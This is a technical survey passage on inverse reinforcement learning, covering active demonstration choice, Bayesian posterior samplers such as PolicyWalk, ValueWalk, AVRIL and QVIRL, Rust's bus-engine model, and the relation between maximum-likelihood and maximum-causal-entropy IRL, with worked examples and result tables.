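Expected information gain, the criterion behind the slower method, is how much the observer expects an answer to reduce its uncertainty. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it to choose the starting point of a whole demonstration, and notes that an earlier rule of thumb for choosing starting points can prevent learning completely. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) connects information gain to performance. If the apprentice's policy has a substantial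 chance of a large loss, there is some state where it has a substantial chance of choosing badly. Observing a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator in that state has at least a certain expected information gain.

### Choosing the environment

An observer who sees behaviour in only one environment cannot distinguish rewards that produce the same behaviour there. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2024) therefore lets the observer choose the environment for each demonstration. For each candidate environment, the observer finds the policy with the lowest expected loss under the current posterior, which is the optimal policy for the mean reward. The observer then picks the environment where this policy's expected loss is highest.

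In the two-state world, after unlimited data from the original environment, the expected loss in that environment is zero. If the switch from state 1 is broken, the best guess is always to stay. Under the Gaussian prior with standard deviation 1, this guess has a 14 percent chance of being wrong and an expected loss of 0.47 from state 1. The observer would therefore ask for a demonstration with the broken switch, because the rewards that still fit the data have different optimal policies there.

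Kleine Buening and colleagues illustrated the method with a maze containing three goal squares and strips of lava. The observer could add or move obstacles, and saw two demonstrations in each maze it designed. After three mazes, it had found all three goals and the lava. An observer that always used the same maze found only the nearest goal, because the demonstrator had no reason to visit the others. Random mazes also didn't reveal all the goals, and some had no route to any goal.

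They also tested a version for simulated robots and a continuous maze. It replaces the posterior with a collection of separate reward estimates, each learned by adversarial training on the demonstrations from one environment. Each observer saw 50 demonstrations. The scores below are for new environments, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 100.

| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment |
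|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

Using several environments helped in three tasks, even when the observer chose the environments at random. Choosing them deliberately gave a further gain only in the maze and in Swimmer. With five to ten runs per task, some of these differences could be noise. In Swimmer, behavioural cloning scored 130 without inferring any reward, probably because the changes to gravity and body shape hardly affected which movements worked.

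## Computing the posterior

With three candidate rewards, an observer can work out the posterior by hand. Most problems, however, have an unknown reward for every state and therefore infinitely many candidates. The likelihood of each candidate depends on its optimal Q-values, and finding those normally requires solving a planning problem. In *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chan and van der Schaar (2021) point out that a single planning problem can take hours to solve if it requires a neural network, and that a sampler would have to solve thousands of them.

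### PolicyWalk

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples from a distribution using only ratios of densities. The sampler starts at some candidate reward and repeatedly proposes a small random change. It moves to the new candidate if the posterior density there is higher. Otherwise, it moves with probability equal to the ratio of the new density to the old, and stays where it is if it doesn't move. In the long run, the share of time it spends in any region equals the posterior probability of that region. Consecutive samples are similar, so the sampler has to run for some time, called the mixing time, before its position no longer depends on where it started.

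PolicyWalk, the sampler that Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, works on a grid of rewards with spacing δ:

1. Pick a random reward R on the grid and find its optimal policy π.
2. Pick a neighbouring grid point R′ at random.
3. Compute the Q-values of π under R′.
4. If some action now has a higher Q-value than the one π picks, find the optimal policy for R′, starting the search from π.
5. Move to R′ with probability min(1, P(R′)/P(R)), where P is the posterior density, and go back to step 2.

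Step 3 takes little computation because the Q-values of a fixed policy are linear in the reward. Step 4 uses policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. A small change in the reward usually changes the optimal policy in only a few states, so a few rounds are enough.

In the two-patch example, consider the policy where the animal crosses from the bare patch and stays in the berry patch. Under this policy, staying in the bare patch is worth 2r(bare) + 3r(berry), and crossing from it is worth 1.25r(bare) + 3.75r(berry). The policy remains optimal as long as r(berry) ≥ r(bare), so the sampler can explore half of all possible rewards without planning again.

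### A guarantee for nearly flat posteriors

Ramachandran and Amir prove that, with a uniform prior, PolicyWalk gets within ε of the posterior in O(N² log 1/ε) steps, where N is the number of states. But the theorem requires every reward to lie between −R_max and R_max, with R_max = O(1/N), so the range of permitted rewards shrinks as the number of states grows.

The proof uses a result by Applegate and Kannan about log densities that are nearly concave. A concave log density has a single peak, so the sampler cannot get stuck on a lower one. If the log density changes by at most L per unit change in the rewards, and falls short of concavity by at most c, the number of steps is

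O(N² × R_max² × L² × exp(2c) × log 1/ε)

The log-likelihood in the 2007 paper is β times a sum of optimal Q-values. This is convex in the reward, the opposite of what the result needs, because each Q-value is a maximum of linear functions. Ramachandran and Amir therefore bound c by the whole range of the log-likelihood. Every Q-value lies between −R_max/(1 − γ) and R_max/(1 − γ), so for n observations

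c = 2βnR_max/(1 − γ)

The proof uses N here instead of n, which amounts to assuming about one observation per state. Under that assumption, and with R_max = O(1/N), c is a constant, L is O(N), and the number of steps is O(N² log 1/ε).

But if the log-likelihood varies by at most a constant, the data can change the odds between any two rewards by at most a constant factor. The theorem therefore covers only posteriors that stay within a constant factor of the prior.

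For ten observations of the animal, with β = 3, γ = 0.8 and R_max = 1, c is 300 and the bound contains a factor of exp(600), or about 10²⁶⁰. Reducing c to 1 requires an R_max of 1/300. Under every permitted reward, the probability of crossing is then between 49.6 and 50.4 percent, so none of them can explain nine crossings in ten.

Rescaling the rewards does not get around the limit on R_max, although Ramachandran and Amir say the limit is "not really a restriction" because multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The optimal policy does stay the same, but the likelihood depends on β times the Q-values. An observer who divides all the rewards by 300 and keeps β at 3 is assuming a far more erratic demonstrator and will get a different posterior. To keep the same posterior, the observer would have to multiply β by 300 as well, which leaves β × R_max,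 the quantity that matters, unchanged and restores c to its old value.

PolicyWalk may still mix quickly on informative data, but the theorem does not show it.

### From Q-values to rewards

Going from Q-values to rewards is much easier than the reverse. The Bellman equation gives

r(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Every table of Q-values is optimal for exactly one reward, and this formula computes it in one step. The reward for staying among the berries is 5 − 0.8 × 5 = 1. The reward for crossing from the bare patch is 3.75 − 0.8 × (0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 3.75) = 0.

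*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) introduces ValueWalk, a sampler that proposes Q-values instead of rewards. It computes the likelihood from the Q-values and the prior from the reward they imply, so no step requires planning.

Since the prior is a density over rewards, the sampler must correct for how the formula stretches or squeezes regions of Q-values. The correction is the determinant of I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities between state-action pairs under the policy that is optimal for the proposed Q-values. The determinant changes only when that policy changes. In the two patches, if the reward depends only on the patch, the sampler can work with two state values, and the determinant is 0.16 whichever patch is better, so it cancels. Bajgar and colleagues found in their tests that leaving out the correction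 made no significant difference.

Replacing the maximum with a softmax makes the whole calculation differentiable. This allows Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a kind of MCMC that uses the gradient to propose distant candidates that are still probable. To separate the effects of the two improvements, Bajgar and colleagues also made an HMC version of PolicyWalk. The table shows the seconds needed to produce one effective sample, which carries as much information as one independent draw.

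| Sampler | Grid with 9 states | Grid with 36 states | Grid with 144 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
| PolicyWalk with HMC | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

With 144 states, HMC made PolicyWalk 13 times faster, and switching to Q-values gave a further 24-fold speedup. On the smallest grid, PolicyWalk and ValueWalk produced matching posteriors.

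That grid had a goal worth 10 in one corner, where the episode ended, and a hazard worth −30 next to it. The posterior for the goal included some mildly negative rewards, but only in combination with negative rewards elsewhere, since an agent may also head for the goal to end the episode and escape something worse. Many of the rewards were strongly correlated, and some had lopsided distributions. A method that treats rewards as independent and Gaussian would miss both the correlations and the lopsidedness.

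For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that computes the Q-values. This version is approximate because it leaves out the determinant and, in the tests, used the logged next state instead of the expectation over next states. It reached the demonstrator's level on three standard control tasks with fewer demonstrations than AVRIL, the leading fast method at the time, but training took 2 to 19 hours, compared with one to five minutes for AVRIL.

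### AVRIL

AVRIL, or Approximate Variational Reward Imitation Learning, is the method that Chan and van der Schaar proposed in 2021. It uses variational inference, which replaces sampling with optimisation. The observer chooses a simple family of distributions q, such as Gaussians, and adjusts q to maximise the evidence lower bound:

E_q[log P(actions | r)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term favours rewards that explain the data. The second, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far q is from the prior. Maximising the bound over the family minimises the KL divergence from q to the true posterior.

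The first term still needs the Q-values of every reward that q considers plausible. AVRIL avoids this by training two neural networks together. One gives a mean and variance for the reward in each situation, and the other gives a single Q-function. For each recorded transition from (s, a) to (s′, a′), the objective adds

log π(a | s) − KL(q ‖ prior) + κ log q(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′))

where π is the softmax of βQ. The last term, with weight κ, ties the two networks together by asking q to give a high density to the reward that the Q-function implies. Without the last two terms, this would be behavioural cloning.

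The formula uses the demonstrator's actual next action a′ rather than the best one, so its Q-values are those of the demonstrator's own policy. Unlike a Boltzmann-rational agent, the demonstrator expects its own future errors, but it gets no entropy bonus.

Chan and van der Schaar applied AVRIL to hospital records of intensive-care patients, where an algorithm cannot test treatments. AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics at least as accurately as the imitation methods they compared it with. The inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average, which makes medical sense, although nobody knows the doctors' true reward.

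The AVRIL paper itself calls it "theoretically suspect" to learn one Q-function for a whole distribution of rewards, since each reward has its own Q-values. The single Q-function implies one reward for each transition, and the last term of AVRIL's objective pulls the approximate posterior q towards that reward. The 2024 ValueWalk paper argues that this makes AVRIL's posterior too narrow.

A short calculation shows how much depends on κ. Suppose that the prior for some reward is a standard normal, and that the Q-function implies a reward of 0 at every visit. If q has mean 0 and variance v, the terms containing v add up to

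½ × [(1 − κ) log v − v]

The best variance is 1 − κ for κ below 1 and zero for κ of 1 or more. The number of visits does not affect this variance, because each visit adds the same terms. In this case, the width of the posterior reflects a setting the observer chose, not the amount of data.

Bajgar and colleagues (2026) saw the same sensitivity. In a grid with nine states, AVRIL with a weight of 0.2 gave five of the rewards a standard deviation below 0.2, whereas sampling gave the same rewards standard deviations between 40 and 64. With a weight of 0.5, nearly all the uncertainty disappeared, and with 0.1 the posterior was essentially the prior.

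### Gaussian Q-values

Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), which Bajgar and colleagues introduced in August 2026, keeps variational inference but places the distribution over the optimal Q-values. A neural network gives each state-action pair a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. Pairs with nearby positions have strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations are necessary because adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state does not affect choices, so the data may determine the differences between Q-values well but barely constrain their overall level.

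To get the reward, QVIRL needs the distribution of the largest Q-value in the next state, and the maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian. An approximation that Clark published in 1961 replaces it with a Gaussian. For two variables with means μ₁ and μ₂, the mean of the maximum is exactly

μ₁Φ(ν) + μ₂Φ(−ν) + ωφ(ν), with ν = (μ₁ − μ₂)/ω

Here ω is the standard deviation of the difference between the two variables, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. A similar formula gives the variance. For more than two actions, the method treats the maximum of the first two as Gaussian, takes the maximum of that and the third, and so on.

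Suppose that two actions have independent Q-values, each with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. The expected maximum is 4.56. A simpler method, which uses only the action with the highest mean, would give 4 and, with γ = 0.8, would overestimate the reward of the previous action by 0.45. Bajgar and colleagues found that the simpler method also worked well in most cases, since one action is often clearly the best.

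The likelihood needs another approximation, because the average of a softmax over Gaussian Q-values has no known formula. QVIRL shrinks each gap between mean Q-values according to its uncertainty:

P(a | s) ≈ 1 / Σ exp(−β(μ_a − μ_b) / √(1 + 3β²ω²/π²))

The sum is over all actions b, including a itself. Here π is the number 3.14…, and ω is now the standard deviation of the difference between the Q-values of a and b. If the animal's gain from crossing has a mean of 0.75 and β is 3, the predicted probability of crossing is 90 percent when the gain is certain and 76 percent when its standard deviation is 1.

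The method then minimises

−Σ log P(a | s) + KL(q(r) ‖ prior)

where q(r) is the distribution over rewards that the Q-values imply. In finite problems the KL term covers every state, including those that the demonstrator never visited. There is no κ to choose, though the version for continuous states does have a weight on the KL term.

This loss differs from the evidence lower bound because it takes the log of each choice's average probability over q, while the bound averages the log probability. If the demonstrator has chosen each of two actions 5,000 times in the same state, the true posterior would put the difference between their Q-values very close to zero. In QVIRL's loss, any distribution over that difference that is symmetric around zero predicts each action half the time, so a wide one fits as well as a narrow one. The fit to the data therefore does not favour reducing the uncertainty,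 however many choices the observer sees.

### Tests of QVIRL

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk's samples on 100 random 8-by-8 grids. The observer saw five demonstrations of at most five steps each. With so few observations per state, this test could hardly reveal the problem with repeated choices. The Wasserstein distance in the table measures how far probability has to move to turn one posterior into the other. Returns are scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the optimal policy scores 100.

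| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein distance from ValueWalk | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 89% | 90% | 52% |
| True choice probability inside the 90% interval | 91% | 91% | 73% |
| Return of the policy for the mean reward | 75 | 71 | −22 |
| Return of the risk-averse policy | 76 | 67 | 37 |

QVIRL's intervals had almost exactly the right coverage, while AVRIL was overconfident even though Bajgar and colleagues tuned its weight on separate grids. The demonstrators followed the choice model the observer assumed, so these figures measure how well each method approximates the posterior, not whether the posterior would be right about people.

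The risk-averse policies maximise the average return over the worst 10 percent of rewards in each method's own posterior. Under ValueWalk's posterior, risk aversion raised QVIRL's worst-case return only from 49.0 to 49.7, well within the margin of error. QVIRL therefore seems to capture the centre of the posterior better than its tails.

QVIRL matched the demonstrator with fewer demonstrations than the other methods in both Lunar Lander (a simulated spacecraft landing) and a highway driving simulator, and its results varied less between runs. The other methods caught up when given 15 demonstrations in Lunar Lander and three in the highway simulator.

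QVIRL also learned two Atari games directly from screen images, which no Bayesian IRL method had done before. QVIRL and its competitors each saw 20 demonstrations and were scored by the log-likelihood they assigned to the demonstrator's actions in games they had not seen. The strongest competitor, IQ-Learn, learns a single soft Q-function.

| Method | Pong score | Pong log-likelihood | Space Invaders score | Space Invaders log-likelihood |
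|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 19.1 | −14.81 | 597 | −18.67 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.43 | 740 | −8.99 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.79 | 658 | −18.62 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.09 | 701 | −5.19 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn and predicted the demonstrator's actions much better. But both games have six actions, so if these log-likelihoods are averages per action, random guessing would score −1.79, better than every method in the table. In Pong, several of the six buttons do the same thing, and a demonstrator that follows a softmax will choose among them almost at random. QVIRL's advantage may therefore come mostly from making less confident predictions.

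When the observer could choose where each demonstration started, QVIRL learned nearly as fast as ValueWalk on the grids, while AVRIL stopped improving after ten queries. In Lunar Lander, starting points chosen with QVIRL's uncertainty estimates worked much better than random ones.

Bajgar and colleagues also tested QVIRL with wrong values of β. With few demonstrations, it predicted best when β was set too low, which models the demonstrator as more erratic than it really was. Slightly underestimating β was generally safer than overestimating it.

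### Other ways around the planning problem

In 2011, Choi and Kim proposed searching for the single most probable reward. According to Chan and van der Schaar, this search still requires solving planning problems and gives no measure of uncertainty. In the same year, Levine, Popović and Koltun used a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that gives similar states similar values. It can represent rewards that are not weighted sums of features, but it requires inverting large matrices.

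*KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) avoids Q-values by learning the likelihood from examples. The observer has demonstrations from earlier tasks whose rewards are known, such as treatment records in which the doctor wrote down the goal. To estimate how likely an action is under a candidate reward, the observer looks at what demonstrators did in similar situations under similar rewards, and gives more weight to closer matches. This technique is called kernel density estimation.

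Mandyam and colleagues prove that, as both the earlier data and the new demonstrations grow without limit, the posterior concentrates on the rewards that produce the demonstrator's behaviour. This requires the earlier rewards to cover the whole space of possible rewards, but the experiments used only two to four. On a 5-by-5 grid with 25 unknown rewards, the method found the goal but got some other states wrong. It did better when the reward had only a few unknown weights. In a simulation of sepsis treatment with three weights, its policies were at least as good as AVRIL's when there were fewer than 1,000 observations.

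### Language models

Researchers have also applied Bayesian IRL to language models, where the demonstrator can be a person who writes or chooses texts, or the model itself. *Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) adapts AVRIL to learn a reward from text that people wrote or approved. The state is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or part of one), and transitions are deterministic. The network estimates a Q-value for every possible next token and a Gaussian distribution over the reward for each partial text.

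The baseline is the standard approach, which gives each complete answer one reward and fits these rewards to people's choices between two answers. Each score measures how often the learned reward was higher for the answer people preferred.

| Data | Standard, GPT-2 | AVRIL version, GPT-2 | Standard, BART | AVRIL version, BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 70.0% | 70.3% | 69.0% | 72.3% |
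| Helpfulness | 69.4% | 72.4% | 67.6% | 74.8% |
| Summaries | 59.3% | 61.8% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

The gains mostly vanished when Cai and colleagues used the GPT-2 rewards to train a larger model. On helpfulness, its answers beat the standard approach's 1.8 percent of the time, lost 1.0 percent of the time and otherwise tied. They also report good accuracy for a version trained only on the preferred answers. But five of its six scores are identical to those of a variant also trained on the rejected answers, so the two sets may not come from separate experiments. None of the tests checks whether the posterior has the right width, which is AVRIL's main weakness.

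Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, use the posterior to audit a model, by inferring what its training rewarded. They treat each answer as a single action, so there is no future to plan for and the original bottleneck disappears. They took several small language models and fine-tuned each one to avoid toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The auditor then saw pairs of short completions, one from the fine-tuned model and one from the original, and tried to recover the reward. It assumed a reward R that is a weighted sum of text features, a Gaussian prior on the weights, and the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax for two options:

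P(o⁺ preferred to o⁻) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(o⁺) − R(o⁻)]))

Here o⁺ is the completion from the fine-tuned model. The formula is well justified even though neither model chose between the two completions. The fine-tuning maximised the expected reward minus c times a penalty for drifting from the original model. The best policy for this objective multiplies the original probability of each completion by exp(R/c) and rescales. If an auditor sees one completion from each model without labels, the odds that a given one came from the fine-tuned model are then exp(ΔR/c), where ΔR is its reward minus the other's. This is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1/c, if the fine-tuning came close to its optimum.

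The inferred reward separated toxic from non-toxic text, and did so more clearly for a model with 8 billion parameters than for one with 1 billion. In a second test, on helpfulness, it scored the fine-tuned model's answer higher about 73 percent of the time at both sizes. The auditor processed the data in five rounds, using each posterior as the next prior. When Bou and colleagues fine-tuned the original model on the mean reward from the later rounds, toxicity fell about as much as with the real classifier. With the reward from the first round, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing repetitive and broken text.

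Bou and colleagues also say that updating in rounds makes the reward more identifiable, because doing so gave a much narrower posterior than a single round. With exact inference, the same data give the same posterior whether they are processed in one round or five. The narrower posterior must therefore come from more data or from the approximation, and neither can distinguish between rewards that predict the same choices.

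They also found that the reward was most uncertain for texts unlike the training data, with a correlation of 0.989. Such a high correlation is unsurprising, because in a linear model with a Gaussian posterior, the variance grows almost automatically with the size of the features.

An auditor who can read both models' probabilities may not need to infer the reward from samples. By the formula above, the log of the ratio of those probabilities for a completion is R/c plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. *IR³* (2026) argues that such an implicit reward is hard to break down into parts, so it instead fits a separate reward network, without a posterior, and searches that network for features that reward cheating.

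## Fitting a reward by maximum likelihood

Many applications need a single reward function, which is found by optimization instead of sampling. The usual choice is the one that makes the observed actions most probable, which is also the most probable reward function under a flat prior. Economists had a working method for finding it by 1987.

### Harold Zurcher's buses

Harold Zurcher ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Every month he decided whether to keep each bus's engine or replace it with a rebuilt one. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) infers Zurcher's costs from about ten years of these decisions.

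Zurcher could tell Rust what it cost to replace an engine, which was $7,513 on the 1975 buses and $9,499 on the newer ones. But Rust had no figures for running costs, or for the goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down on the road. Engines in the newer buses cost about 25 percent more to replace, yet Zurcher replaced them 57,600 miles earlier on average. Rust concluded that running costs presumably rose faster on those buses.

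*Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?* (Ferrall, 2021) restates the model that Rust emphasised, which covers the 37 buses from 1975. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement, in units of 5,000 miles. Keeping the engine for a month has a reward of −0.001cx. Replacing it has a reward of −K and resets x to zero. The monthly discount factor is 0.9999, and each option also has a private Gumbel shock with β = 1. Rust used the odometer readings directly to estimate how quickly the buses accumulated miles, which left c and K to infer from the decisions.

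His nested fixed-point method has two loops:

1. Guess c and K.
2. In the inner loop, solve the soft Bellman equation for these costs, which gives the probability of replacement at each mileage.
3. Compute the likelihood of the decisions that Zurcher actually made.
4. In the outer loop, adjust c and K to raise the likelihood, and return to step 2 until no adjustment helps.

The inner loop takes most of the computation. Under Kang's bound, each pass through the soft Bellman equation may leave up to 99.99 percent of the error when γ is 0.9999, so reducing the error tenfold could take 23,000 passes. Rust's algorithm therefore makes only a few passes before switching to Newton's method, which treats the equation as a system to solve directly.

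The estimates were 10.075 for K and 2.293 for c. Since K stands for $7,513, one unit of reward is worth about $746, and every 5,000 miles on an engine adds $1.71 to its monthly cost. At 200,000 miles, the added cost is $68 a month. The private shocks are much larger, with a standard deviation of about $960. They have to account for everything else Zurcher knew about a bus, such as which parts had just failed.

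Rust also tested whether Zurcher looked ahead at all, by refitting the model with a discount factor of zero. He wrote that the data "clearly reject" that model, but the p-value was 0.053. Ferrall rebuilt the data from the original files, found small discrepancies in how Rust had coded the mileage, and got a p-value of 0.078. The replication archive for *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, which covers 12 estimates and six such tests, describes the p-values as essentially the same as Rust's.

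The implied costs are a better argument against the myopic model. Both versions predict a replacement probability of about 3 percent at 315,000 miles. With K still at 10.075, a manager who ignores the future would replace engines that often only if an engine with that mileage cost about $4,900 more to run in a single month than a new one. The two versions fit almost equally well because a higher running cost can have the same effect on replacement as foresight. If running costs could take any value at each mileage, both would fit perfectly, so the test relies entirely on the assumption that costs rise linearly with mileage.

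### Rewards as multipliers

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey derived the same kind of estimator in 2010 without starting from a likelihood. As in the taxi study, the observer describes each state and action by a list of features φ(s, a). Let F_D be the demonstrator's expected discounted feature totals, and F_π the same totals for a policy π. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, any policy with F_π = F_D earns as much true reward as the demonstrator, whatever the weights are.

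Of the policies that match the totals, maximum causal entropy IRL picks the one with the most causal entropy H(π):

maximise H(π) subject to F_π = F_D

Gleave and Toyer mention a game-theoretic justification for this choice. If an adversary may pick any true distribution that fits the data, predicting with the highest-entropy one minimises the worst-case expected log loss.

To solve the problem, give each feature a multiplier w that prices a mismatch in its total:

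L(π, w) = H(π) + w · (F_π − F_D)

For fixed w, the term w · F_D does not depend on the policy. The rest is the expected discounted sum of w · φ(s, a) plus the entropy of the policy in each state. An agent with reward w · φ and an entropy weight of 1 maximises this same quantity, so the best policy is a softmax over soft Q-values. The multipliers are therefore the reward weights, or the reward weights times β if the demonstrator's β is not 1.

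It remains to find w. Let J(w) be the agent's soft value at the start, so that the maximum of L over policies is

G(w) = J(w) − w · F_D

When w changes slightly, the best policy changes too, but this has no first-order effect on L because the policy was already at a maximum. Only the direct effect counts, so the gradient of G is F_w − F_D, where F_w is the feature total of the best policy for w. To minimise G, the observer repeats the step

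w ← w + α (F_D − F_w)

where α is a step size. The change in the weights is proportional to the observed totals minus the predicted ones. If the demonstrator spends more time on motorways than the model predicts, the weight on motorways goes up.

When the steps stop, the policy matches the demonstrator's totals and has the most entropy of all policies that do. This is because L equals entropy for any matching policy, and this policy maximises L. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the problem min-max IRL because the method minimises L over rewards and maximises it over policies.

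Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates*, showed that Rust's method has the same policy and expected gradient as maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning when the reward is a weighted sum of features. The bottleneck in both methods is that each gradient step requires the observer to solve the soft Bellman equation and then compute how often the resulting policy visits each state.

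### One step by hand

In the two-patch example, γ = 0.8, β = 1 and the animal's attempts to cross succeed 75 percent of the time. The only feature is being in the berry patch, and its unknown weight w is the reward for a step there. By symmetry, the animal chooses to stay in the berry patch with the same probability q that it tries to cross from the bare patch. The log odds of trying to cross from the bare patch are 0.75w.

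Let b be the expected discounted number of steps among the berries, starting from the bare patch. Starting among the berries instead adds 1.25 steps, whatever q is. So

b = 0.8 × (b + 0.75q × 1.25), which gives b = 3.75q

Suppose the true w is 1 and the log is long enough to give exact averages. The animal crosses 67.9 percent of the time, and the observed total is 2.55. The observer starts with w = 0, which gives a q of 0.5 and a predicted total of 1.875. The gap is 0.67, so a step with α = 1 moves w to 0.67.

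Under the new weight, the animal would cross 62.3 percent of the time, for a total of 2.34. The gap is now 0.21, and the next step takes w to 0.88. Two more steps give 0.96 and 0.98.

The Boltzmann-rational model has a likelihood gradient too. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) computes it one choice at a time. It takes the feature totals that follow the chosen action, if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and subtracts the average of these totals over all the actions the model might have chosen. It finds the totals either by iterating a Bellman-like equation or by solving a linear system that assumes the optimal policy stays fixed when the reward changes slightly. The paper presents the linear system as an approximation, but a slight change in the reward does leave the optimal policy fixed unless two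 actions tie. The two methods should therefore agree almost everywhere, which fits the paper's finding that they were about equally accurate.

### When the two problems coincide

Gleave and Toyer warn that min-max IRL equals maximum likelihood only if the transitions in the demonstrations match the true transition probabilities exactly, which they usually don't in a finite log. In 2026, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour derived the difference between the two methods for tasks with a fixed end time T.

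For one recorded trajectory, the min-max loss is J(r) − Σ r_t, the soft value of the task minus the reward that the demonstrator collected. The likelihood loss is −Σ log π(a_t | s_t). The softmax turns each term of the likelihood loss into values:

−λ log π(a_t | s_t) = V_t(s_t) − r_t − E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t]

Now add and subtract V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}), the soft value of the state that the demonstrator actually reached, and sum over the trajectory. The values of the intermediate states cancel, leaving

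−λ Σ log π(a_t | s_t) = J(r) − Σ r_t + Σ δ_t

where δ_t = V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − E[V_{t+1}(s′) | s_t, a_t]

If the starting state is random, there is also a δ_0, the soft value of the actual starting state minus J(r).

The extra term δ_t measures luck, and is positive when the demonstrator lands in a better state than its action would lead to on average. It subtracts from V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) its expected value given the state and action, so it averages to zero under the true transition probabilities, however the demonstrator chooses its actions. With unlimited data, the two losses therefore differ only by the factor λ, and the same rewards minimise both, even if the demonstrator doesn't follow the softmax model.

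With deterministic transitions, each action has only one possible result, so every δ_t is zero and the two problems have the same solutions for a log of any length. With random transitions, the δ_t in a finite log rarely cancel out. Their sizes depend on the candidate reward through V, so the two problems can have different solutions.

Suppose the animal makes one choice in the bare patch, and then the run ends. Reaching the berries is worth w, and β is 1. In ten runs, the animal tries to cross six times.

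| Successes in six attempts | Maximum likelihood estimate of w | Min-max estimate of w |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.54 | −0.54 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 1.85 |

Maximum likelihood uses only the attempts, which are all that the animal controls. Min-max IRL has to match the number of arrivals. If all six attempts succeed, the fitted policy must reach the berries 60 percent of the time, which requires trying to cross 80 percent of the time. If only three succeed, the fitted reward implies that the animal dislikes berries.

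With enough free reward parameters, the min-max problem may have no solution. Suppose the observer also includes a penalty for each attempt. An arrival bonus of k and an attempt penalty of 0.75k cancel on average, so together they change neither the choices nor the likelihood. But if all six attempts succeeded, they add 6k − 4.5k = 1.5k to the reward collected in the log. The min-max loss then falls without limit as k grows. To prevent this, the observer has to bound the reward weights, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do in their analysis of weighted features.

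The second part of their theorem is about behavioural cloning. If the candidate rewards are λ log π for each policy π in any given class, every soft value is zero. Luck in the transitions then has no effect, so min-max IRL gives the same answer as fitting the policies directly, even when transitions are random.

### Convexity

The min-max loss is easier to minimise because it is convex in the reward. J(r) is the highest expected reward plus entropy bonus that any policy can get. For a fixed policy, this sum is an affine function of the reward, and a maximum of affine functions is convex. Subtracting the collected reward, which is linear, keeps the loss convex. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss is also convex in the weights, so every local minimum is a global one.

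The likelihood loss also includes the luck terms, which can make it non-convex. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this with a two-step task that starts in state X, with λ = 1. The first action has no reward. Action A leads to Y, and B leads to X or Y with equal probability. At the second step, A has reward θ_X in X and θ_Y in Y, and B has reward zero. The log contains a single run, in which the demonstrator chose B, happened to land in Y, and then chose A. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour evaluate the likelihood loss at two rewards and at their midpoint, and the decomposition splits each loss into its two parts.

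| θ_X, θ_Y | Min-max loss | Luck | Likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 0.346 | 0.946 | 1.292 |
| −1, 3 (halfway) | 0.275 | 1.368 | 1.643 |
| −4, 2 | 0.426 | 1.054 | 1.480 |

The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. A high θ_Y explains the second choice but makes the first unlikely, because a demonstrator who valued Y that highly should have taken the sure route to Y. The min-max loss does not have this hump.

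When transitions are random, the observer therefore has to choose between an estimate that ignores luck and one that is easier to compute. With two cost parameters, as in Rust's model, the observer can choose the first and search from many starting points. With thousands of weights, convexity matters more. If the reward is a neural network, however, neither loss is convex in the network's parameters.

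### One loop instead of two

The inner loop becomes a serious obstacle in robotics, where solving for the best policy can mean a full run of reinforcement learning. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*, stop it after one step. Each round of their algorithm has three parts:

1. Compute the soft Q-values of the current policy under the current reward.
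2. Replace the policy with a softmax over those Q-values.
3. Draw one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy, and adjust the reward parameters to raise the first trajectory's total reward relative to the second's.

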